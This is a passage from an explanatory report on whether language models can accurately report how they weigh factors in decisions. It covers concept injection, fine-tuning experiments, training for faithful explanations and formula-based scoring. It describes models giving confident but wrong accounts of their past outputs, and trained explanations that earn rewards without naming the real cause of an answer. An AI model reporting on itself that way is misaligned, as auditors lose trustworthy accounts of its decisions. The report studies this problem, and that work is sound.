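The classifier did at least as well in every case, so the published scores do not provide evidence of privileged access. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that a better version of the test might still provide it.

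### Can a model detect a change inside itself?

An experimenter can also change the network's activations without changing the text. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, by Jack Lindsey of Anthropic, calls this concept injection. Lindsey recorded a model's activations after the prompt "Tell me about dust" and subtracted the average activations for other words, which left a pattern that represents dust. He then added that pattern to the model's activations while it read a question asking whether it could detect an injected thought.

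When a concept was injected at the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named it in about 20 per cent of trials. It did so before the concept had appeared in its answer, so it couldn't have inferred the concept from its own words. In 100 trials without an injection, it never claimed to detect one. Lindsey also asked unrelated questions to check whether the injected patterns simply made the model more inclined to answer yes, and they didn't increase the number of yes answers.

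A second experiment is closer to asking a model to explain a past decision. Lindsey put an out-of-place word, "bread", into the model's previous answer and asked whether the word was intentional. The model usually called it an accident. When he also injected the concept of bread into the activations before that word, the model tended to accept it as intended. The visible text was the same in both cases, so the model's account of its past output depended partly on its earlier internal state.

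That dependence makes the report grounded, but the report was still wrong, because the model had not chosen the word. A grounded but inaccurate report can mislead an auditor as much as an accurate report that isn't grounded.

### The dispute over concept injection

Singh and colleagues accept that concept injection rules out guessing from the text, but they dispute the conclusion that models detect the injection itself. In the original test, the model's state was unusual in every trial with an injection, so a model could succeed by responding to any unusual state.

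The researchers therefore added trials in which they told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with a concept, without changing its activations. When the only choices were "injection" and "nothing", Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B often classified these prompts as injections. When the researchers added a third choice for manipulation through the text, Llama did little better than chance and Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened. Gemma-3-27B also failed this version. The researchers couldn't run the test on Lindsey's Claude models because it requires access to a model's activations.

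*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) found that models could detect that something had happened but could not reliably identify the concept, and often guessed a common word. However, Lindsey's 20 per cent figure counts only trials in which Opus 4.1 named the right concept, so the model seems to have had more specific information at least some of the time.

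Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) offer the most detailed evidence on the other side in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*. They showed a model ten tokens and injected a concept at one of them, or at none. The model had to name the position or answer "none". The text was always the same, so an outsider who read it had only a 10 per cent chance of guessing the right position.

| Model | Correct position after an injection | Correctly answered "none" |
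|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 54% | 89% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44% | 63% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 66% | 88% |

These rates somewhat overstate how well the models do in general, because the researchers had selected the concepts that each model located best in earlier trials. But Zou and colleagues also traced how the models produced their answers. One small group of components affected whether the model reported a change, and one or two others helped to select the position. When the researchers redirected those one or two components to a different token, the models most often named that token instead, which is strong evidence that the reports were grounded.

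Part of the remaining disagreement is about what should count as introspection. Zou and colleagues count detecting an internal change as introspection if the report depends on that change internally and doesn't directly translate it into an answer. Singh and colleagues want evidence that the network represents its own state as a state. They compare current results to a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever some internal number gets too large. Such a rule would be reliable without monitoring anything in a richer sense.

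This last question matters less for auditing decisions than for a theory of mind. A simple mechanism that reliably reported the weight of safety would be useful whether or not it counted as introspection. The practical problem with anomaly detection is that knowing something unusual happened doesn't show which attribute decided the case.

### From injected concepts to decision weights

In the injection experiments, a language model's report about itself sometimes reflects an internal state that nothing in the text reveals. Such reports therefore can't all be repetitions of what people usually say, and it would be wrong to dismiss a reported weight merely because a language model produced it.

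Concept-injection experiments provide much less support for the accuracy of any one reported weight. An injected concept is present in the network at a certain moment, whereas a weight describes how choices would change if the options were different, and the network may contain no single quantity that corresponds to it. The network could more plausibly detect how much safety contributed to one choice, but that alone would not reveal the general weight.

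The injection experiments also differ from ordinary decisions because the injected pattern is strong and out of place, and the prompt tells the model to look for it. When Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, just 2 of 50 answers suggested that it had recognised the injected concept. A mechanism that detects anomalies would find none when a model weighs safety against efficacy in the ordinary way.

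A comparable test for weights would change how much safety counts inside the model, then ask the same question about its weight in a fresh context. If the reported weight followed the change, the report would be grounded. If it was also closer to the revealed weight than another model's guess made with similar compute, that would be evidence of privileged access. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) proposes a similar comparison for its own task, which involves simple internal signals. A different model would be trained to predict the first one's responses. The paper leaves open whether models have privileged access before special training until this comparison is done.

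## Can a model report weights that training gave it, and can it learn to report better?

Researchers can change an attribute's weight, meaning how much it counts in a model's choices, by fine-tuning the model, which means training it further on new examples. If they draw the new weights at random and the examples contain only choices, the model can't guess the weights from common sense and can't have read them during training. An accurate report must then come from the changes that training on those choices made in the network.

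Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, ran this test on GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, two OpenAI models from 2024. They invented 100 characters, each with one kind of decision to make. Macbeth always chose between condos, for example, and Thor between refrigerators. The options differed on five attributes, and each character had five target weights, drawn at random between −100 and 100. A character chose the option with the higher total

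$$U = \sum_{i=1}^{5} w_i x_i$$

where $w_i$ is the weight of attribute $i$ and $x_i$ is the option's value on it, rescaled so that feet and dollars are comparable. Suppose Macbeth's weights are −80 for ceiling height and 30 for floor area, and two condos are equal on everything else. A condo with values of 0.9 and 0.8 on these attributes gets −48, and one with 0.2 and 0.3 gets −7. Macbeth therefore takes the small condo with low ceilings.

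Each model trained on 50 choices per character, 5,000 in all. It then made 50 new choices per character, and the researchers estimated its revealed weights by fitting a logistic regression to these. The revealed weights correlated with the targets at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini, so both models had learned the preferences fairly well.

The researchers collected reported weights in new contexts by showing the models pairs of options and asking how heavily they had weighted each attribute, on a scale from −100 to 100. The prompt told the models not to state their choice, so they could not infer the weights from a visible choice. The researchers averaged ten reports per character.

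### Reports before and after training

| Reports and the weights they were compared with | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Untuned model's reports, tuned model's revealed weights | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Tuned model's reports, its own revealed weights | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| The same, after training on accurate reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| New characters, before training on reports | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| New characters, after training on reports | 0.71 | 0.70 |

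The first row controls for guessing. If a tuned model had kept some of its old common-sense preferences, a common-sense report would have been partly right. The untuned models' reports were almost unrelated to the tuned models' weights, so such guessing explains very little of the 0.54 and 0.50. Singh and colleagues, who are sceptical of most claims about introspection in language models, call this the most carefully controlled positive result in the field.

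A correlation of 0.54 leaves about 70 per cent of the variation in the revealed weights unexplained. In a second experiment, Plunkett and colleagues tried to improve the reports by fine-tuning each model again on correct reports for half of the characters. They tested each model on the other half, then swapped the halves and averaged the results. The correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75. The models had never seen correct reports for the characters they were tested on, so they can't have memorised the answers.

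The third experiment tested whether the improvement extended to preferences the researchers had not instilled. They used 100 new characters with new kinds of decisions, such as Jean Valjean choosing between cereals. The models had not been trained on these characters, so they had to choose based on their own idea of what each would like. Training on reports about the original 100 characters raised the correlations for the new ones from 0.46 to 0.71 and from 0.40 to 0.70.

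This is the most useful result for an auditor, who usually wants to know about preferences a model already has. But the first two experiments used random weights, which a model could not infer from common sense. Here, common sense about what Jean Valjean would like could shape both the choices and the reports, so another model might also have guessed the weights.

The training could also have taught the models how to use the scale. The prompt asks how "heavily" the model weighted each attribute. A higher price makes a condo less attractive, so the correct answer for price might be −90, but a model might reasonably answer 90. Suppose the revealed weights for a condo are 80 for light, 60 for quiet, −90 for price, −70 for commuting time and 20 for ceiling height. A model that reports every size correctly but leaves out the minus signs gets a correlation of −0.31. Once the model learns to include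 them, the correlation rises to 1, although the model has learned nothing new about its preferences. This can't be the whole explanation, since a model couldn't reach 0.54 on random weights without getting many of the signs right, but it could still account for part of the improvement in both experiments.

### How training might bypass the decision

Because the weights were random, the model couldn't have reported them accurately by guessing from common sense. But accurate reports don't establish grounding, which means that the report causally depends on the decision process. In *Tests of LLM Introspection Need to Rule Out Causal Bypassing*, Morris and Plunkett (2025), two members of the research team, later pointed out that an intervention can produce both a new internal state and an accurate report of it without the report depending on the state. Fine-tuning changes many numbers in the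 network at once, so the examples of Macbeth's choices might install a dislike of high ceilings in the part that chooses and, separately, a description of Macbeth as a man who dislikes high ceilings in the part that answers questions about him.

Morris and Plunkett worry that a description learned in training may fail in new situations, because training can't cover every context in which someone might ask for one. A report that depends on the decision process could stay accurate in those situations.

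Training on behaviour alone can affect how a model answers questions about itself. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) describes fine-tuning Qwen3-8B to begin its answers to 500 questions with words picked at random from a list of 50. Afterwards, the model could answer questions such as "What will my first word likely be?", which the training had not included. The researchers restricted its answers to the 50 words, which made the task easier. The model may have used the process that would have produced the word, or it may have just learned to associate each question with a word and given that word whenever the question came up.

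Using characters adds another ambiguity. A model asked to imagine that it is Macbeth may treat the weights as facts about Macbeth. If it uses the same stored facts to choose a condo and to report its weights, the report is grounded in the sense that matters for an audit, even though the model has not examined itself in any richer sense. The report is not grounded if the model stores one copy of the facts for choosing and another for reporting. These cases are hard to distinguish from behaviour alone, so the next step was to look inside a network.

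### Good decisions long before good reports

Atkinson and colleagues repeated the experiment with open models, whose internals anyone can inspect. They fine-tuned five sizes of Qwen3, from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, on the choices of 100 characters but not on reports of their weights. They measured decision performance as the correlation between revealed and target weights, and faithfulness as the correlation between reported and revealed weights.

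All five models reached a decision performance of about 0.9, but their reports were much worse. Before the fine-tuning, every model except the smallest had been more faithful than chance, probably because common sense guided both its choices and its reports. As the random preferences replaced the common-sense ones, faithfulness fell, and only the 32-billion-parameter model began to recover. The 4- and 8-billion-parameter models ended with negative scores. A model that knew nothing about its new weights should score about zero, and Atkinson and colleagues have no firm explanation for the negative scores.

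In a longer look at the largest model, decisions and reports improved at very different times:

| Training step | Decision performance | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.82 | 0.25 |
| 3,000 | 0.92 | 0.83 |

At step 1,000, the model chose much as the characters would but could hardly describe their preferences. By step 3,000 it could describe them, although training between those steps included no examples of such reports. The researchers tried 15 combinations of training settings and kept the one with the best average of decision performance and faithfulness, so the score of 0.83 comes from a favourable run.

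The delay may occur only in this model, and only when it answers without written reasoning. When the model could reason in writing before answering, its faithfulness stayed comparatively high throughout training. In Google's Gemma-4, faithfulness either rose with decision performance or stayed low. Only the 31-billion-parameter version ever reached a decision performance of at least 0.9 and a faithfulness of at least 0.8 at the same time. All the other runs that learned the decisions well had a faithfulness of 0.3 or less.

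### Where the network stores a preference

A network processes text in layers, each working on the output of the one before. Atkinson and colleagues left the original network unchanged and trained an adapter, a small set of additional numbers attached to every layer. Everything the model learned about the characters was therefore in the adapter, and they could look for it by removing the adapter one layer at a time (ablation).

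The researchers removed the adapter from the first layer, then from the first two, and so on through all 64 layers. At each step, they measured how well the model's choices and reports still matched the target weights. They repeated this starting from the last layer. If the adapter stores a preference around a certain layer, the match should change most when the removal reaches that layer. This change came five or six layers earlier in the faithful version of the model, from step 3,000, than in the unfaithful version, from step 1,000.

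One possible reason is that the original network already has a mechanism, at a certain depth, for putting stored facts into words. A preference stored after that depth can still influence the choice between A and B, but the mechanism can't use it in the report. Atkinson and colleagues tested this idea on the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3, which had failed to report faithfully when they trained all 40 of its layers. When they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20 layers and froze the rest, the reports became markedly more faithful, while decision performance remained at 0.75 or higher.

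Training fewer layers also means training fewer parameters, which might have improved faithfulness regardless of which layers were trained. To test this, the researchers trained only the later layers, and faithfulness was around zero or negative. This is good evidence that the location of a preference affects whether the model can report it, at least in Qwen3-14B. Nobody has explained why preferences move to earlier layers during longer training.

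### Do the decision and the report use the same parts?

If a report is grounded, the parts of the network that produce the decision should also help produce the report. Atkinson and colleagues tested this with attribution patching, a method for estimating how much each part of a network contributes to an output.

They first trained small additional adapters, each for a single new character. For each character they trained two, one on the unfaithful version of the 32-billion-parameter model and one on the faithful version, using the same data and starting values. They kept 32 pairs in which both models chose well, but one had faithfulness below 0.3 and the other above 0.9.

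They then turned each small adapter up from zero to full strength in seven steps. At each step they calculated how sensitive the output was to every part of the adapter, and from this they estimated each part's share of the total change. They did this once for prompts that asked for a decision, where the output is "A" or "B", and once for prompts that asked for a report, where it is the digits of the weights. Each adapter therefore had two lists of scores, $d$ for the decision and $r$ for the report. The cosine similarity of the lists is

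$$\cos(d,r) = \frac{\sum_i d_i r_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i d_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i r_i^2}}$$

The similarity is 1 when the scores in the two lists are in the same proportions and 0 when no part has a nonzero score in both lists. For example, with three parts, a decision list of 4, 3, 0 and a report list of 3, 4, 0 have a similarity of 24/25, or 0.96. A decision list of 0, 3, 4 and a report list of 4, 3, 0 overlap only in the middle part, so their similarity is 9/25, or 0.36.

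The average similarity was 0.34 in the faithful models and 0.08 in the unfaithful ones, a difference of 0.26 (95 per cent interval 0.16 to 0.36). In the faithful models, the parts that mattered most for both the report and the decision were in layer 38. In the unfaithful models, layer 38 mattered most for the report but layer 49 mattered most for the decision, which fits the idea that the preference arrived too late to affect the report.

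Because attribution scores are only estimates, the researchers checked them with an intervention. They switched on only the parts of an adapter that had scored highest for one task, then tested the model on the other task. The unfaithful adapters needed 8 to 12 times as many parts as the faithful ones to recover the same share of the full adapter's effect. So in the faithful models, much of what drives the choice also drives the report.

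The method compares the two computations without anyone having to read the report, which could help where nobody can check a model's statements against its behaviour. It isn't ready for that use, because the two groups' similarity scores overlap and one score can't establish whether a model is faithful. Also, all 32 faithful models were built on one version of the underlying model and all 32 unfaithful models on another. Any other difference between those versions, such as 2,000 more training steps on the decisions, could explain why the groups' scores differ.

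To avoid this problem, Atkinson and colleagues compared characters within the unfaithful version of the model, which reported some characters' weights much better than others'. Similarity and faithfulness correlated at only 0.197, with an interval from 0.006 to 0.375. The correlation is in the expected direction but far too weak for an auditor to rely on.

### Rewarding a mention only when it matters

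A developer can also train explanations directly. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, from July 2026, used reinforcement learning, in which a model produces several answers and training makes the better-rewarded ones more likely. The researchers inserted something into a question and checked whether the model's answer changed. An explanation earned a reward of 1 if it mentioned an insertion that had changed the answer or left out one that hadn't, and 0 otherwise.

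Half of the training questions had influential insertions, so a model couldn't do well by always or never mentioning the insertion. The insertions were either random words or opinions in favour of a wrong answer, such as "My teacher believes the answer is A." The table gives phi, the correlation between whether an insertion influenced the answer and whether the model mentioned it, before and after training on the same kind of insertion.

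| Insertion | Model | Familiar data sets, before and after | New data sets, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random word | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.05, 0.54 | −0.07, 0.07 |
| Random word | Qwen3-8B | 0.21, 0.40 | 0.07, 0.09 |
| Opinion | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.04, 0.66 | 0.01, 0.25 |
| Opinion | Qwen3-8B | 0.06, 0.61 | 0.05, 0.69 |

Training produced large gains on new questions from the data sets used in training. On new data sets, training with random words hardly helped, while training with opinions helped Llama somewhat and Qwen a great deal. Transfer between the two kinds of insertion was weak. Training on opinions raised Llama's result on random words from 0.048 to 0.178, but after training on random words it reached only 0.057 on opinions. (The paper's discussion reverses these two results; the figures here follow its table.) Qwen showed no clear transfer in either direction.

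A model may be able to report the influence of opinions without any access to its decision. When an opinion changes an answer, the new answer will usually be the one the opinion recommended, so a model could mention the teacher whenever its answer agrees with the teacher's. Suppose that 50 of 100 opinions changed the answer, always to the recommended one, and that the model had already favoured the recommended answer in 10 of the other 50 cases. This rule would give a phi of 0.82, higher than any score in the table, and an outsider who sees the question and the answer could apply it just as well. There is no such rule for random words, which may be why training on them did not carry over to new data sets.

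The reward also checks only whether the inserted word appears in the explanation. In one example, the researchers inserted "tutorially" into an answer option about giving directions in an organised fashion, and Llama stopped choosing that option. After training, its explanation was that the speaker would not worry about directions "organized in a tutorially fashion". This earned the full reward, although it did not identify the odd word as the reason the answer had changed.

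Before training, the researchers determined which insertions were influential, and they didn't update these labels as the model changed. If the model's decisions drifted towards the old labels, agreement could rise without better disclosure. The paper gives conflicting accounts of whether the final tests used the old decisions or new ones, and it doesn't measure any such drift.

Larger models show a similar mix of gains and limits. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, rewarded written reasoning that helped another model predict how the first would answer if the question did not include a cue, such as a professor's supposed opinion. With models of up to 235 billion parameters, this raised the monitor's accuracy at detecting a cue's influence by 35 points. It didn't help with cues that argued against an answer, and the gain was only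 2 points for more general changes to a question.

### Access or a better guess?

Training can produce accurate reports that don't depend on the state they describe. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* demonstrates this using the activation of a single neuron, which experimenters can control exactly. After ordinary training on correct values, models reported the activation well on new text. But when the researchers replaced the activation with a different value while the model was reading, reports for neurons in late layers were no better than chance, unless the word in question came at the very end of the text. The models had learned to estimate the activation from other information that usually goes with it.

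When the training included replaced values, and a report was correct only if it followed the replacement, the reports followed replacements much better. They also became more accurate on unfamiliar kinds of text, where the old cues were less reliable. The ability didn't extend to neurons or layers outside the training. Training a model to report decision weights in the same way would require changing a decision weight inside the network without changing anything else, which is much harder than setting one neuron.

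The best evidence that training can teach more than imitation comes from Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*. They trained Qwen3-8B to state how its answer would change if someone removed a cue, such as a hint in a multiple-choice question. All the training explanations described the model's behaviour before training. A penalty kept the model's answers close to the old ones, but some shifted anyway. On new questions where the old and new behaviour called for different explanations, the trained model described its new behaviour in 79 per cent of cases for hints, 82 per cent for moral judgements and 63 per cent for refusals. A model that only imitated its training examples would have described the old behaviour.

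Guo and colleagues also copied internal activations from one prompt to another and found that the copies that changed the answer also changed the explanation, with a correlation of 0.89. Without the penalty, the correlation was 0.527, and the trained model described its old behaviour better than its new one. These explanations cover one cue at a time instead of five weights, but they suggest that training can tie a report to current behaviour if the behaviour doesn't drift too far from the examples.

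Developers may be able to train a model to report better without knowing the right answers. In *Self-CTRL*, Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026) taught a model to imitate 100 biased coins. For half of them, the training included only sequences of heads and tails, and the model could produce suitable sequences but not state the biases. The researchers then rewarded the model when the bias it stated predicted the sequences it produced. On ten coins left out of this step, the agreement between the model's stated biases and those measured in its sequences rose from an $R^2$ of 0.24 to 0.64, where 1 is perfect agreement. A model trained on the true biases of the other coins reached 0.62. Developers could reward reported weights in the same way, by how well they predict the model's choices.

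Training can also improve agreement by changing the model's behaviour to match its reports. Pres and colleagues used the same method to make a model's responses fit its stated rules about harmful requests, which reduced its failures on a safety test from 15.0 to 0.5 per cent. A developer may want this, but an auditor who needs to explain decisions made before the training would get a report that describes the model's new behaviour.

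*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) reports that, after fine-tuning, models explained their own internal processes better than other models did, even when those models were more capable. This is evidence of privileged access in the practical sense, but Singh and colleagues don't consider it evidence of a special faculty, because a model already works with its own internal representations, while another model first has to learn to interpret them.

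### Models without this training

Together, these experiments show that a language model can accurately report numerical weights it could not have guessed, and that in some networks the decision and the report share a cause. All the evidence on weights comes from choices between options with five labelled numerical attributes, and the researchers designed those choices to follow a weighted sum. The charity's model reads free text and may weigh experience differently for a junior and a senior post, in which case it has no single weight for experience to report.

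An unmodified model's reports may also match its choices only because the same text shaped both, as in the washing-machine review example. Such reports can be useful, but they are likely to be wrong where the model's choices differ from what people say, which is where an auditor most needs them.

Training runs on the same 31-billion-parameter Gemma-4 model produced equally good decisions, but the model's reports were very faithful after some runs and nearly useless after others. So a model's size and the quality of its choices don't show whether its reports are reliable, and an update could change the reports while leaving the choices much the same.

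The charity could check its own model by comparing the weights the model reports with the weights revealed by a few hundred of its rankings. It would then already have the revealed weights, so it would need the reports only for decisions it had not measured. Plunkett and colleagues found that better reporting carried over from condos and refrigerators to cereals, but they tested only choices between options with listed attributes.

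## What changes when the decision is computed from the scores?

Reported weights, behavioural models and interventions are all attempts to explain a decision the language model has already made. To avoid having to explain the decision afterwards, the charity could ask the model only to score each applicant on experience, writing and fit, instead of ranking them, and use a formula to turn the scores into a decision. The scores would then cause the decision by construction, as in the reweighted judges of *JudgeProfile*.

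### Three scores, three weights and a threshold

Suppose the charity gives experience a weight of 0.5, writing 0.3 and fit 0.2, and interviews anyone with a total of at least 7. Dana's scores were 8, 5 and 7, so her total is

$$0.5 \times 8 + 0.3 \times 5 + 0.2 \times 7 = 6.9$$

Dana misses the threshold by 0.1. Another 0.2 points for experience, 0.33 for writing or 0.5 for fit would have earned her an interview. The charity can tell her so without editing her file or running the model again. Lee, with scores of 5, 9 and 8, gets 6.8 and misses too. If the charity moved 0.1 of the weight from experience to writing, Lee would rise to 7.2 and Dana would fall to 6.6.

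These results are certain because they are arithmetic, but they depend on the scores. Whether Dana gets an interview therefore also depends on how the system chooses a score from the model's probabilities, a setting that is not in the formula. The model's most likely rating for her fit was 7, but "8" and "9" together had a probability of 55 per cent. If the system prints the most likely digit, she never gets an interview. If it draws a digit at random according to these probabilities, she gets one 55 per cent of the time. If it uses the average of 7.7, her total is 7.04 and she always gets one.

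### Learning the weights from past cases

The charity could choose its weights as a matter of policy, or learn them from cases where it knows the right decision. Muric, Delay and Minton (2024), in *Interpretable Cross-Examination Technique (ICE-T)*, took the second approach. They started with a yes-or-no question, such as whether a patient speaks English according to the medical records. GPT-4 wrote four related questions, for instance whether the patient had needed an interpreter. A language model then answered all five for each record. They converted the answers to numbers (1 for yes, 0 for no, 0.5 for unknown) and trained a small conventional classifier on labelled records to combine them.

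Across 17 tasks, average micro-F1 was higher when a classifier computed the decision from the scores than when the model was asked the original question alone. It rose from 0.700 to 0.892 for GPT-4 and from 0.683 to 0.845 for GPT-3.5. For two-way decisions, micro-F1 equals the share of correct answers. The comparison favours the new method because the classifier was trained on labelled examples, while the direct question included none. The researchers also chose the best of several classifiers by its results on the test cases.

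Another of their analyses gives a rough idea of how much the labels helped. A classifier trained on GPT-3.5's answers to one question, picked at random from ten, averaged about 0.76, and with more questions it reached about 0.82. Roughly half of the improvement over 0.683 therefore seems to come from training on labels rather than from asking more questions.

### IDEA: weights from the model's own ratings

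An organisation often has no past cases with known right answers. He, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *IDEA*, get the weights from the language model itself. For a loan decision, the procedure has four steps:

1. The model describes 20 situations that would lead to a particular outcome and condenses them into yes-or-no factors, such as stable employment. It then checks whether the factors distinguish the outcomes and cover the information in the case.
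2. The researchers describe hypothetical applicants by these factors alone, in up to 256 combinations. The model rates how likely approval is on a seven-step scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely".
3. The researchers fit a logistic regression to the ratings.
4. For a real applicant, the model marks each factor as yes, no or undetermined. It fills in the undetermined ones in 50 plausible ways, and the system averages the formula's probabilities.

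The formula is

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = a + \sum_{j} b_j x_j + \sum_{j<k} c_{jk}\,x_j x_k$$

where $x_j$ is 1 if factor $j$ is present and 0 otherwise, $b_j$ is its weight, and $c_{jk}$ is the extra effect of having factors $j$ and $k$ together. Fitting it requires numbers, but nobody knows in advance what probability "likely" stands for in a model's answers. The procedure starts with values from psychological research and fits the weights. It then adjusts the value of each phrase towards the formula's predictions for the cases that received it, and repeats both steps until they settle.

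In the credit example, stable employment has a weight of 1.82, plus 0.62 if the applicant's debts are also acceptable. Other interactions aside, stable employment multiplies the odds of approval by about 6, or by about 11 for someone with acceptable debts.

The researchers compared IDEA with asking the same model directly for a probability. The average covers five data sets, on credit, share prices and three kinds of everyday reasoning.

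| Model | Average, direct | Average, IDEA | Credit, direct | Credit, IDEA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-4B | 71.4% | 71.6% | 56.1% | 53.3% |
| Qwen-3-8B | 71.7% | 73.2% | 58.6% | 60.3% |
| Qwen-3-32B | 73.2% | 78.6% | 63.0% | 68.9% |

The smallest model gained almost nothing, and its credit decisions got worse. Misread factors caused 58 per cent of its errors in a sample, compared with 32 per cent for the largest model. GPT-5.2, a stronger model, reached nearly the same accuracy without a formula, at 77.9 per cent, by answering directly after written reasoning.

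Removing the interactions leaves a plain weighted sum like the charity's, which is easier to explain but lowered the 32-billion-parameter model's accuracy to 71.0 per cent, below the 73.2 per cent it got when asked directly. Seven factors can have up to 21 interactions, although the fitting procedure sets some of them to zero. With interactions, a single weight no longer shows a factor's full effect, so He and colleagues also report the average change in probability when a factor switches from no to yes. For stable employment, the change is 28 percentage points.

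### Removing a factor from the formula

Setting a factor's weight and interactions to zero completely removes its effect on the formula, whereas telling a model in the prompt to ignore a factor removed only 6 to 43 per cent of its effect. In one example, deleting credit history from the formula raised an applicant's probability of approval from 21.6 to 52.3 per cent.

If a factor's weight is zero, changing its score doesn't change the decision. The paper calls this perfect exclusion, but it follows from the algebra and holds only while the other factors keep their values. In practice, missed payments might also make the model mark "acceptable debt ratio" as no. Credit history would then still affect the decision through the debt factor, even though its own weight is zero.

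The formula also uses only the factors on its list. Three credit analysts named nine factors, six of which were among IDEA's seven. The other three were an existing relationship with the bank, regional economic conditions and the quality of a guarantor. Adding them raised accuracy by 2.3 points.

People can correct such omissions by editing the factors. Experts who did this fixed 38 of 100 wrong decisions. The same advice given in words fixed 12 when the model reasoned without a formula. But the test included only cases that IDEA had got wrong, so it doesn't show how many correct decisions the edits would have made wrong.

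### Adding up contributions case by case

IDEA applies the same weights to every loan applicant. In *Interpretable Probability Estimation with LLMs via Shapley Reconstruction*, Nan, Wen and colleagues (2026) instead calculate each factor's contribution separately for each case. To find how much a patient's age adds to the risk of a stroke, they pick a random selection of the patient's other details and ask the model for the probability of a stroke with and without the age. They then convert both answers to log-odds and subtract. The average difference over ten selections approximates a Shapley value, a measure from game theory for dividing a joint result among its contributors.

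Adding the contributions to a base rate gives a new probability:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \phi_0 + \sum_i \phi_i$$

Here $\phi_0$ is the base rate in log-odds and $\phi_i$ is the contribution of factor $i$. For data in tables, the researchers replace a missing detail with a typical person's value, because the word "unknown" could itself raise the model's estimate.

One patient was an 82-year-old woman who smoked. The base rate was 1 per cent, or −4.60 in log-odds. Hypertension added 1.64, age 1.17, smoking 0.85 and heart disease 0.66, while her sex subtracted 0.08. The total was −0.36, which corresponds to a probability of about 41 per cent.

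Deleting the hypertension term leaves 12 per cent, but the system might give a different estimate for the same woman without hypertension, because the other contributions are averages over selections that often included hypertension. The researchers would have to question the model again to get that estimate. The effect of changing a case is therefore harder to predict here than in IDEA, where the weights stay fixed.

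The next table compares the reconstruction with the average of five direct estimates. The measure is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher probability than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Task | GPT-4.1-mini, direct | GPT-4.1-mini, reconstructed | Gemini 2.5 Pro, direct | Gemini 2.5 Pro, reconstructed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High income | 0.819 | 0.851 | 0.864 | 0.876 |
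| Heart disease | 0.807 | 0.816 | 0.816 | 0.844 |
| Stroke | 0.816 | 0.814 | 0.834 | 0.826 |
| Loan default | 0.629 | 0.655 | 0.529 | 0.654 |
| Return to hospital | 0.641 | 0.630 | 0.672 | 0.659 |

For the first four tasks, the reconstruction's standard errors are between 0.02 and 0.03, so only Gemini's gain on loan default is large compared with the noise. The method is also slow, taking about 93 seconds per patient on the stroke data.

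### When the model does the arithmetic itself

A system can display scores and weights without using them to determine the decision. In *DecisionFlow* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025), the language model lists attributes, assigns weights and scores, and writes out a formula. It then calculates the totals and picks an option in the text it generates. In one failure, it calculated 0.9 × (0.8 + 0.6) = 1.26 for one strategy and 0.9 × (0.6 + 0.7) = 1.17 for the other, then chose the second, whereas code that selected the highest total would have chosen the first.

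The weights can also differ between options. In an example about two injured people, the model gave the chance of survival a weight of 0.85 for one person and 0.9 for the other. This didn't affect the result, but a model that can set different weights for each option could make the totals support either choice.

GPT-4o averaged 79.25 per cent accuracy on medical triage with DecisionFlow, compared with 69.25 per cent with the best alternative prompt. However, Qwen2.5-7B did worse with DecisionFlow than when asked directly on a task about which fruit to plant (55.0 against 58.3 per cent). Three people checked 80 cases and found that the scoring and filtering step was the least accurate.

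Splitting a judgement into parts can reduce accuracy if the parts leave out something that matters. In *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels*, Zhang (2026) had models judge whether a reference text fully supported an answer. On one data set where incomplete answers should lose marks, checking the answer claim by claim was 7.25 to 15.5 points less accurate than judging it as a whole. A list of the answer's claims doesn't include what the answer omits. Checking each claim in the reference instead was 12.5 to 21.3 points more accurate than judging the answer as a whole.

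### The formula explains the new system

If the charity adopts a formula, it can explain its future decisions, but it still won't know why the model ranked Lee first, because the formula and the model's direct judgement are different ways of deciding. Qwen-3-32B got 68.9 per cent of credit cases right with IDEA and 63.0 per cent when asked directly, so the two methods must have disagreed on at least 5.9 per cent of cases.

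The computed estimate can differ greatly from the model's direct answer in a single case. Asked directly, a model gave one hospital patient a 35 per cent chance of returning within 30 days, while the reconstruction by Nan and colleagues gave 79 per cent. The patient did return, so 79 per cent was the better estimate here, but the eight contributions used to compute it don't explain the model's answer of 35 per cent. For an ordinary statistical model, Shapley values and the model's base output add up exactly to its original prediction. A language model's answers about different selections of facts may be inconsistent, so the sum can be a new estimate.

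### Scores that carry more than their names suggest

Even in the new system, the formula explains only how the scores produce the decision. Each score is still an unexplained judgement by the language model. In the hospital example, the published figure gives the same summary, about a stable course of chemotherapy, under both "recent clinical trajectory" and "resolution of the acute issue". The first contributed 0.10 to the sum and the second 0.83, without which the estimate would fall from 79 to 62 per cent. Unless the figure contains a misprint, either the heading or chance caused the difference, and the sum can't show which.

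Researchers have studied a similar problem in concept bottleneck models. These are neural networks that convert an input, often an image, into scores for named concepts and then predict an outcome from those scores with a simple formula. Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025), in *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?*, describe leakage, where a concept's score carries information that helps predict the outcome but isn't part of the concept. In their illustration, a network that classifies celebrities as male or female encodes the name of a basketball team in its score for "young".

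*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) expresses this kind of leakage as

$$I(\hat C_i; Y) > I(C_i; Y)$$

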